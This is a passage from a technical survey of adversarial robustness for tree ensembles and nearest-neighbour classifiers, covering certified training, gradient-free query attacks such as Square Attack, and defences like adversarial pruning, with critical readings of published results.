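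They can also choose the next stump optimally. For each feature, they try thresholds just outside the range that each training example can reach, at most two per example. With the threshold fixed, the score is a weighted sum of leaf values, so the loss at each allowed input is convex in the new stump's two values. The largest of these losses is also convex, so ordinary convex optimisation finds the best values. Each round solves its own min-max problem exactly, but the stumps from earlier rounds stay fixed, so the final ensemble may not be the best possible.

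For deeper trees, the method adds up each tree's separate minimum, the calculation that gave −2.5. Training grows each new tree to reduce the resulting upper bound on the robust loss, then prunes branches that don't reduce it. Every added tree therefore lowers the bound on the training set, which an attack-based method can't guarantee.

The table shows their results for boosted trees of depth 4. It gives the percentage of test examples misclassified under the worst ℓ∞ change, which they computed exactly with the integer program.

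| Data set | Budget | Ordinary | Adversarial boosting, ℓ∞ | Four-case splits | Certified training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.3 | 81.0 | 27.0 | 13.1 | 6.6 |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 55.2 | 46.8 | 40.3 | 35.7 |
| cod-rna | 0.025 | 37.6 | 24.8 | 24.2 | 21.3 |
| Digits 2 and 6 | 0.3 | 89.6 | 15.1 | 6.9 | 3.8 |
| Sandals and sneakers | 0.1 | 99.8 | 14.1 | 13.2 | 8.0 |
| Speed limit 100 and roadworks signs | 8/255 | 6.0 | 8.4 | 9.7 | 4.7 |

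Certified training had the lowest robust error on all eight data sets in the study. On the roadworks signs, both approximate methods were worse than no defence. Certified training modestly reduced clean accuracy, raising clean error from 3.4% to 6.9% on cod-rna and from 22.7% to 27.3% on diabetes.

The bound was far tighter on the trained models than in the two-stump example. The certified digit model had a true robust error of 3.8% and a bound of 4.1%, while the ordinary model had a true robust error of 89.6% and a bound of 100%. Training on the bound evidently favours trees for which the bound is accurate, as happens with interval bounds for networks. For stumps, Andriushchenko and Hein compared training on the bound with training on the exact robust loss. Neither was consistently better, and the exact version took about four times as long.

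The certified digit model is robust because it places nearly all its thresholds between 0.3 and 0.7, where a perturbation of up to 0.3 can't push a black or white pixel across them. The ordinary and adversarially boosted models have many thresholds close to 0 or 1, which an attacker can cross with tiny changes.

Andriushchenko and Hein conclude that boosted trees should not be trained adversarially when a tight upper bound is available. Their results support this, but their adversarial training used only ten steps of random search as its attack, and they didn't test adversarial boosting that trains on exact worst cases.

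On images, the best certified networks still do better. At a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the certified trees guaranteed correct predictions on about 25% of test images and had a clean accuracy of 42%, compared with 32% and 49% for a 2018 network trained with interval bounds. The gap is remarkably small, given that each test in a tree looks at a single pixel value.

### How much of the min-max problem each method solves

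None of these methods finds the tree ensemble with the lowest robust loss. They treat the attacker differently, but all build the model greedily, one split or one tree at a time.

| Method | How it handles the attacker | What it optimises at each step |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial boosting | Heuristic attack, which may miss the worst change | The next tree, on clean and attacked examples |
| Four-case splits | Four of the possible arrangements | One split |
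| Cost-aware splits | Greedy arrangement within cost limits | One split |
| GROOT | Exact worst case for the split | One split |
| Log-sum-exp | All cells, with a smooth upper estimate of the maximum | The next tree |
| Certified trees | Upper bound on the whole ensemble's robust loss | One split, then pruning of the tree |
| Boosted stumps | Exact worst case for the whole ensemble | The next stump, optimally |

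Boosted stumps come closest to min-max training, since every round solves a genuine min-max problem. But they can't represent interactions between features, and this restriction seems to hurt robustness more than the loose bound does. On the digits, the certified trees had a robust error of 3.8%, compared with about 9% for the stumps.

### Accuracy, robustness and running time

Gerlach and colleagues compared eight training methods on six data sets, using the exact integer program to measure robust accuracy. They set each budget so that an ordinary random forest would lose about 10% of its correct predictions. The table shows median results for a small set of radar signals (Ionosphere) and for a 10,000-example sample of card payments with many features. Training times are in seconds on a single processor core and exclude tuning.

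| Method | Radar: clean | Radar: robust | Radar: time | Payments: clean | Payments: robust | Payments: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary forest | 92% | 83% | 0.15 | 77% | 10% | 0.32 |
| Ordinary boosting | 85% | 80% | 0.19 | 76% | 3% | 2.20 |
| GROOT forest | 94% | 92% | 0.53 | 77% | 76% | 2.51 |
| Forest with four-case splits | 94% | 88% | 0.28 | 76% | 73% | 2.20 |
| TREANT forest | 91% | 88% | 2,905 | – | – | Over the 48-hour limit |
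| Boosting with four-case splits | 91% | 80% | 0.29 | 74% | 41% | 3.14 |
| Certified boosting | 92% | 90% | 36.4 | 78% | 78% | 2,823 |

GROOT offers the best combination of robustness and training speed here. It is about as robust as certified boosting and trains about 70 times faster on the radar data and 1,100 times faster on the payments data. Small differences on the radar data mean little, because its test set has only about 70 examples. On some other data sets, tuning an ordinary forest for robustness did almost as well as robust training. Boosting with four-case splits helped much less than Chen and colleagues had found, and Gerlach and colleagues don't know why.

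The payment results need some caution. An ordinary forest should have lost a tenth of its correct predictions under this budget, but the forest in the table lost almost nine-tenths, so a budget chosen on one forest apparently doesn't suit another with different settings. A model can also gain robust accuracy by predicting the more common label most of the time, as Gerlach and colleagues suspect ordinary boosting does on this data set. Certified boosting has the same clean and robust accuracy on the payments, which could mean that it is robust or that it largely ignores its input. Separate accuracies for each label would show which explanation is right.

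Models that train quickly can still be slow to verify. Forests trained with GROOT or four-case splits took 10 to 100 times longer to verify than to train, while models trained with certified boosting took about a tenth of their training time to verify. Exact verification time also grew roughly exponentially with the depth and number of trees. This affects the choice of method because tuning for robustness requires verifying every candidate model. Gerlach and colleagues saved time during tuning by verifying only a small sample of the validation data, and they suggest using approximate verification at that stage.

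## Gradient-free attacks and nearest-neighbour classifiers

The exact attacks on trees require access to the model's thresholds and leaves. Other attacks use only the model's outputs on chosen inputs, so the same attack works on a network, a random forest or a model that nobody can inspect.

### Searching with queries alone

The simplest substitute for an input gradient is a finite difference. The attacker raises one coordinate by a small width h, runs the model again and divides the change in loss by h. A full estimate takes one query for the unchanged input and one more for each coordinate. The ZOO attack builds its steps from such estimates.

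On a piecewise-constant model, the estimate depends heavily on h. The two-stump model from the previous section outputs −1 below 0.4, 2 from 0.4 to 0.6, and 0.5 above 0.6. The example is x = 0.5 with label +1, and the attacker can choose any input from 0.35 to 0.65.

| Inputs compared | Losses | Estimated slope | Resulting move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.51 | 0.127 and 0.127 | 0 | None |
| 0.50 and 0.62 | 0.127 and 0.474 | 2.89 | Right, where the prediction stays correct |
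| 0.38 and 0.62 | 1.313 and 0.474 | −3.50 | Left, to an adversarial example |

A finite difference with a small step gives the true derivative, which is zero and therefore useless to the attack. Wider steps compare points in different cells, which can help, but taking the difference on only one side of the input sends the attack the wrong way.

Random search proposes a change, runs the model, and keeps the change if the loss rises, without estimating a slope. Here, a search that tries the two ends of the allowed range finds the worst cell in two queries.

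An attacker who sees only the predicted label can still search along the decision boundary. The attack starts from any misclassified input, such as 0.2, and repeatedly halves the interval between it and the original input, here 0.5. After four queries, the boundary must lie between 0.3875 and 0.40625, so an adversarial example exists about 0.1 away from the original. The label is constant on each side of the boundary, but the attacker can use the distance to the boundary to find promising directions. Suppose the nearest threshold is 0.1 away on one feature. A direction that changes this feature by 0.5 per unit of travel reaches the threshold after 0.2 units, and one that changes it by 0.8 reaches it after 0.125. *Symmetry Defense Against XGBoost Adversarial Perturbation Attacks* (Lindqvist, 2023) describes OPT, an attack that turns the search into a continuous optimisation problem of this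 sort. HopSkipJump, another label-only attack, alternates between halving the interval and sampling random points to estimate which way to move next.

### Square Attack step by step

Square Attack, the random search in AutoAttack, needs the model's scores. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, give this procedure for an ℓ∞ budget:

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, and set each colour channel of each stripe to +ε or −ε at random.
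2. Choose the size of a square from a fixed schedule, and place the square at random.
3. For each colour channel, add either +2ε or −2ε to the whole square.
4. Clip the result to the perturbation set and the valid brightness range. Every value in the square is then at one of its two limits.
5. Run the model. Keep the change if it reduces the correct label's lead over the best wrong label, and otherwise discard it.
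6. Repeat from step 2 until the model misclassifies the image or the queries run out.

The squares shrink as the search goes on, much as APGD shortens its steps. If the first squares cover half of a CIFAR-10 image, they are 23 pixels wide. With 10,000 iterations, the attack halves their area eight times, reducing their width to one pixel.

Andriushchenko and colleagues chose squares because convolutional networks are especially sensitive to them. The columns of a table have no spatial layout, so on tabular data the attack amounts to pushing random groups of features to their limits. Because Square Attack tries no values in between, it would miss a dip in a tree ensemble's score that occurred only when a feature was between 0.42 and 0.45, inside the allowed range.

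On ImageNet, the attack needed 1.8 to 3 times fewer queries on average than the previous best ℓ∞ attack of its kind. Andriushchenko and colleagues also prove that a general form of random search converges to a point with zero gradient. The proof assumes a smooth function, and they note that one of its conditions doesn't directly hold for their squares. Convergence to zero gradient would be uninformative for a tree ensemble, because the gradient is already zero at the starting point.

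### What the queries cost in training

A seven-step PGD attack on a CIFAR-10 image takes seven forward and seven backward passes. Seven steps using finite differences, one coordinate at a time, take 21,511 forward passes, and Square Attack may use up to 10,000. At Square Attack's limit, one epoch over 50,000 training images takes 500 million forward passes, while PGD takes 700,000 forward and backward passes combined.

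Square Attack often needs far fewer queries because it stops at the first misclassification. But an attack used for training would have to continue past that point, because the inner maximisation requires the largest loss. Fooling the model also takes more queries as training makes it more robust.

Small tabular models are a more realistic case. With 48 features, 20 steps of finite differences take 980 queries per example, while a short Square Attack might use 150. Running that Square Attack on 10,000 examples takes 1.5 million predictions, which is practical for a small tree ensemble, even if the attack is repeated several times.

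### Repeating the attack or adding one batch

Min-max training solves the inner problem again whenever the model changes. It takes less compute to attack a finished model once, add the adversarial examples to the training data with their correct labels, and retrain. Many papers call both procedures adversarial training.

The difference matters even for a single threshold. Suppose a classifier answers "positive" above 0.7, the training data are a negative example at 0.2 and a positive one at 0.8, and the budget is 0.2. The attack can move the positive example across the threshold to 0.6, but it can't move the negative one far enough to cross. Retraining with the new point added can put the threshold anywhere between 0.2 and 0.6. If it lands at 0.25, the attacker can cross it by moving the negative example to 0.4. A second round of attack and retraining would put the threshold between 0.4 and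 0.6, where neither example can cross it. The adversarial boosting of Kantchelian and colleagues repeats the attack in every round, although the old trees stay fixed.

### Min-max optimisation from function values

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Min-Max Optimization without Gradients*, repeat both halves of the problem without gradients. Their method, ZO-Min-Max, takes one estimated descent step for the outer variable, then one estimated ascent step for the inner variable, and projects each back onto its allowed set. Write z for the variable being updated, d for its number of coordinates and L for the loss. The estimate is

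(d / (qμ)) × the sum over i of [L(z + μuᵢ) − L(z)] uᵢ

where u₁ to u_q are random directions of length 1 and μ is the width of the difference. Each estimate takes q + 1 queries on a given example, which can be far fewer than one per coordinate.

After T iterations with b examples per batch, the distance from a stationary point, suitably measured, is provably at most of order 1/T + 1/b + d/q, where d is the number of coordinates and q is the number of directions sampled per step. At a stationary point, an exact gradient step would move neither variable. More iterations reduce only the first term. With 3,072 coordinates and ten directions, d/q is 307, and reducing it to 0.1 would take about 30,000 directions per step. A meaningful guarantee therefore requires giving up most of the saving in queries, though the method may do better in practice than its bound.

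The proof also assumes that the loss is differentiable, that its gradients change at a limited rate, and that it is strongly concave in the inner variable. The gradients must therefore exist for the proof to apply, even though the algorithm doesn't use them. Tree ensembles aren't differentiable, and the loss of a neural network generally isn't strongly concave in the inner variable.

The estimator can still give a useful direction on a step function, because its average is the gradient of a smoothed loss. In one dimension, this gradient equals the two-sided difference that gave −3.50 in the table. The theorem doesn't cover step functions, and Liu and colleagues use the method to design attacks, including attacks that poison training data, rather than to train robust models. They also discuss Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to past queries and doesn't require differentiability,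 but usually becomes impractical beyond a small number of variables.

### A 2026 test on security classifiers

*Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, from July 2026, tests random forests and XGBoost against all three kinds of query attack. Its four data sets cover phishing links (10,000 examples, 48 features), ordinary network traffic (UNSW-NB15; 82,332 records, 43 features), connected devices (NF-ToN-IoT; 40,000 sampled records, 10 features) and encrypted traffic (HIKARI-2021; 20,000 sampled records, 83 features). Every feature has a standard deviation of 1, so a budget of 0.3 allows a shift of 0.3 standard deviations.

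The study summarises robustness by averaging accuracy over budgets from 0 to 0.3, so the figures below are higher than accuracy at a budget of 0.3.

| Data and model | Clean accuracy | ZOO | HopSkipJump | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing, forest | 0.977 | 0.915 | 0.805 | 0.793 |
| Phishing, XGBoost | 0.981 | 0.980 | 0.653 | 0.362 |
| UNSW-NB15, forest | 0.964 | 0.806 | 0.844 | 0.184 |
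| UNSW-NB15, XGBoost | 0.974 | 0.886 | 0.806 | 0.299 |
| NF-ToN-IoT, forest | 0.998 | 0.679 | 0.517 | 0.482 |
| NF-ToN-IoT, XGBoost | 0.998 | 0.973 | 0.516 | 0.460 |
| HIKARI-2021, forest | 0.998 | 0.654 | 0.619 | 0.492 |
| HIKARI-2021, XGBoost | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.894 | 0.438 |

XGBoost would look almost immune if tested only with finite differences. The gap between ZOO and Square Attack on XGBoost averaged 0.53 to 0.58 on every data set across five random seeds, so it is not due to chance. Forests are also piecewise constant, but these had deeper trees, and more thresholds would give small differences more chances to cross one. The study's explanation for the forests' different result is instead the smoothing effect of averaging many trees.

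On the phishing data, ZOO did no better against XGBoost with eight times as many features per estimate or ten times as many steps. The study's conclusion that the failure is intrinsic to the piecewise-constant surface goes too far, because neither experiment widened the difference h, and a wide two-sided difference was enough in the two-stump example.

#### Augmentation with Square Attack

For the defence, the study ran Square Attack on training examples at a budget of 0.3, added adversarial copies equal to 25% of the training set, and retrained. It tried this one-off procedure on only two of the four data sets.

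XGBoost gained most on the phishing data, where its average accuracy under Square Attack rose from 0.372 to 0.755 and its clean accuracy fell by only 0.001. On UNSW-NB15, it gained 0.075 under Square Attack, 0.081 under HopSkipJump and 0.045 under ZOO. Gains against attacks that weren't used in training suggest that the decision boundary itself improved.

The forests did less well. On UNSW-NB15, the forest's score rose from 0.184 to 0.340 under Square Attack, but it gained nothing under HopSkipJump and only 0.006 under ZOO. At the full budget of 0.3, which was also used to make the training examples, its accuracy was just 7%. On the phishing data, the forest's score fell from 0.769 to 0.720. The study attributes this to a training budget that was too large for a model that was already fairly robust, and recommends tuning the budget. The drop may also be partly noise, since the study's two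 measurements of the same undefended forest differ by 0.024.

The obvious next experiment would be to repeat the attack on each retrained model. Stronger attacks may also be possible, since this one was limited to 150 queries and to test sets of 120 to 300 examples. As with the malware vectors, some of the changed records may be impossible in practice, for example because their byte counts don't match their packet counts.

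### An ensemble without an inner search

*Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors* (Memarzadehsaghezi, Madani and colleagues, June 2026) drops the inner maximisation. Its method, RESSAP, starts from a trained classifier and gives a feature a high score if shuffling its values lowers accuracy a lot but adding small random noise to them changes accuracy little. It then trains several classifiers on different subsets of high-scoring features, with Gaussian noise added to the data. For each prediction, it picks some of these classifiers at random and adds up their probabilities.

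The test used 600 synthetic points with ten features each. A query attack fooled the original support vector machine (a classifier that separates the classes by a wide margin) every time, but fooled the ensemble only 32.49% of the time. The ensemble also raised clean accuracy from 94.2% to 96.5%. The attack's success rate rose to 35.63% without the random choice of classifiers and to 36.80% without the noise, so neither accounts for much of the improvement. Removing the feature selection raised the success rate to 51.45%.

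The method is meant to make attacks take more queries, and it did so for 78% of inputs. But the attack uses binary search, and one misleading random answer can send the search the wrong way. An attacker could repeat each query and take the majority answer, though this would require more queries. Memarzadehsaghezi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test real data or other robust methods.

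### Nearest neighbours and the data they store

A k-nearest-neighbour classifier gives an input the most common label among the k closest stored examples, which for k = 1 is the label of the closest example. It has no weights to adjust by gradient descent, so if k and the distance measure are fixed, training can only change the stored data.

The inner problem can be solved exactly for a classifier that uses one nearest neighbour. Each stored example has a cell, the set of inputs closer to it than to any other stored example, and with Euclidean distance the cell has flat sides. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) use these cells in the region-based attack in *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification*. For each cell whose label differs from the current prediction, the attack uses a linear program to find the cell's closest point to the input in ℓ∞ distance. The nearest of these points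 is the best possible adversarial example.

The number of regions grows rapidly with k, the number of neighbours. For 2,000 stored examples and k = 3, there are about 1.3 billion possible sets of three neighbours. The approximate attack therefore checks only the regions around the 50 closest stored examples with a different label. Every adversarial example it finds is valid, but a closer one may exist. The same attack works on decision trees, whose regions are boxes.

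#### Why adding adversarial examples can backfire

Suppose the classifier stores a negative example at 0.2 and a positive one at 0.5. The boundary is at 0.35, which is 0.15 from each. The attack moves each example just across the boundary, the positive one to 0.34 and the negative one to 0.36. Augmentation adds these perturbed copies to the stored examples with their original labels. The boundaries are now at 0.27, 0.35 and 0.43, and each original example is only 0.07 from the nearest boundary, so the defence has roughly halved the classifier's robustness at those points.

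#### Adversarial pruning

Yang and colleagues instead use adversarial pruning. For a chosen radius r, it deletes as few examples as possible so that any two remaining examples with different labels are more than 2r apart.

Suppose r = 0.1, with negative examples at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6 and positive ones at 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The negative example at 0.6 is too close to the positive ones at 0.5 and 0.7, and no other pair with opposite labels is within 0.2. Pruning deletes the example at 0.6, because keeping it would mean deleting two positives. The boundaries were at 0.35, 0.55 and 0.65, and only 0.35 remains. A positive test input at 0.52 is now 0.17 from the nearest boundary instead of 0.03, but a negative test input at 0.6 is now misclassified. Every remaining example is at least r from the boundary, but new inputs may be closer, such as one at 0.34, which is only 0.01 away.

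The method draws an edge between every conflicting pair of examples and looks for the smallest set of examples that touches every edge. With two labels, a standard matching algorithm finds this set efficiently. With three or more, the problem is NP-hard, but a greedy method deletes at most twice as many examples as necessary.

#### The r-optimal classifier

Pruning approximates the classifier that would be ideal if the data distribution were known. Yang and colleagues define astuteness as the probability that a new example gets the right label and no change smaller than r alters the prediction. Maximising astuteness is the same as solving the min-max problem over all possible classifiers, with the plain error as the loss.

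Two inputs with robust predictions and different labels must be at least 2r apart, since otherwise their midpoint would be within r of both and would need both labels. The r-optimal classifier therefore uses one set of inputs per label, with the sets at least 2r apart and chosen to maximise the probability that an input lies in the set for its correct label. It assigns each label to every input within r of that label's set. When r is zero, this is the Bayes optimal classifier, the most accurate one possible.

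Pruning solves the same problem using the training examples instead of the distribution. Yang and colleagues expect a classifier trained on the pruned data to approximate the r-optimal one if the examples are representative, but they don't prove how close the approximation is. UCSD ML's *Adversarial Robustness for Non-Parametric Classifiers*, a blog post on the work, describes the deleted examples as the trade-off between robustness and accuracy.

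#### The comparison with adversarial training

Yang and colleagues tested both defences on nine two-label data sets, using r = 0.3 and features scaled from 0 to 1. The table shows results for the 1-nearest-neighbour classifier on six of them. The last two columns give the average distance to the closest adversarial example after each defence, divided by the average distance before it, so a figure below 1 means the defence made the classifier less robust.

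| Data set | Examples kept | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after pruning | Distance ratio, adversarial training | Distance ratio, pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 473 of 483 | 95.0% | 95.0% | 0.82 | 1.41 |
| Forest cover | 1,417 of 2,000 | 72.5% | 68.5% | 0.61 | 4.38 |
| Diabetes | 379 of 568 | 69.5% | 66.0% | 0.83 | 4.69 |
| Fourclass | 453 of 662 | 100% | 75.0% | 0.93 | 3.09 |
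| Half-moons | 1,144 of 2,000 | 92.0% | 84.0% | 1.05 | 2.78 |
| Digits 1 and 7 | 11,128 of 13,007 | 97.5% | 96.5% | 0.88 | 1.39 |

Adversarial training reduced the distance on eight of the nine data sets, which fits the example with two stored points. It increased the distance on six of the nine for single trees, and on six for forests. But Yang and colleagues attacked each training example only once and then retrained, so their experiment compares pruning with a single round of augmentation. Pruning also beat the robust splits of Chen and colleagues on six data sets for single trees and seven for forests.

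The largest gains call for some caution because the distances cover only examples that the model classifies correctly. A model could therefore score very well by giving almost every input the same label. On the diabetes data, a 3-nearest-neighbour classifier that gave every input the same label was also 66.0% accurate.

### Can one neighbour beat adversarial training?

Hagai and Weiss (2024), in *On Adversarial Training And The 1 Nearest Neighbor Classifier*, claim that the 1-nearest-neighbour rule outperforms TRADES, a strong form of adversarial training that also penalises differences between a network's outputs on clean and perturbed images. They built 135 two-class tasks, such as dog against frog, with 45 each from CIFAR-10, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing).

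Part of the evidence comes from perturbed training images. The nearest-neighbour rule had a robust accuracy of 100% on those from CIFAR-10. This is almost guaranteed, because a stored image is its own nearest neighbour and, by the triangle inequality, no perturbation shorter than half the distance to the closest image of the other class can change its label. The result is therefore weak evidence of robustness on new images. The table shows results for test images only, with TRADES tuned separately for each task.

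| Data and classifier | Clean | ℓ∞ attack | ℓ2 attack | Average of the two attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, nearest neighbour | 75.1% | 58.8% | 53.0% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 92.7% | 73.4% | 27.9% | 50.6% |
| MNIST, nearest neighbour | 99.6% | 79.4% | 85.4% | 82.4% |
| MNIST, TRADES | 99.9% | 97.1% | 0.7% | 48.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST, nearest neighbour | 97.4% | 72.7% | 71.2% | 71.9% |
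| Fashion-MNIST, TRADES | 97.0% | 79.1% | 2.1% | 40.6% |

TRADES performs best on all three data sets against the ℓ∞ attack used in its training. Under attack, the nearest-neighbour rule performs best only against ℓ2 changes and on the average that includes them. On CIFAR-10, that average is unimpressive, because a classifier that always answers "dog" would be right on half the images of each dog-and-frog pair under any attack.

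The ℓ2 radii are very large, although Hagai and Weiss describe the ℓ2 perturbations as only slightly different from those used in training. They chose the smallest ℓ2 ball that contains the ℓ∞ ball, which gives a radius of 1.74 on CIFAR-10, where the usual benchmark uses 0.5. On MNIST, the radius is 8.4, enough to turn 70 pixels from black to white. Mądry and colleagues had already warned that an ℓ2 perturbation of size 4.5 can change which digit a person sees.

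The MNIST figures also appear inconsistent. Hagai and Weiss report nearest-neighbour robust accuracy of 85.4% for ℓ2 and 79.4% for ℓ∞, and say they computed it exactly. But every ℓ∞ perturbation in the test is also an allowed ℓ2 perturbation, so exact robust accuracy can't be higher under ℓ2 than under ℓ∞. Unless the two tests used different images, at least one figure is wrong.

Training TRADES on both kinds of attack barely changed the results on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack fell to 5.8%, which looks more like failed training than a fair test of training for both norms. The comparison favours the networks in one respect, because the attack on them was approximate and may have overstated their robustness.

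The experiments confirm Maini and colleagues' finding that networks trained for one norm can be fragile in another. They don't show that nearest neighbours are a better image classifier, and Hagai and Weiss suggest comparing images in some other feature space rather than by their raw pixels. The distance guarantee would then apply to changes in the features, but a small change in the pixels can change a network's features a lot.
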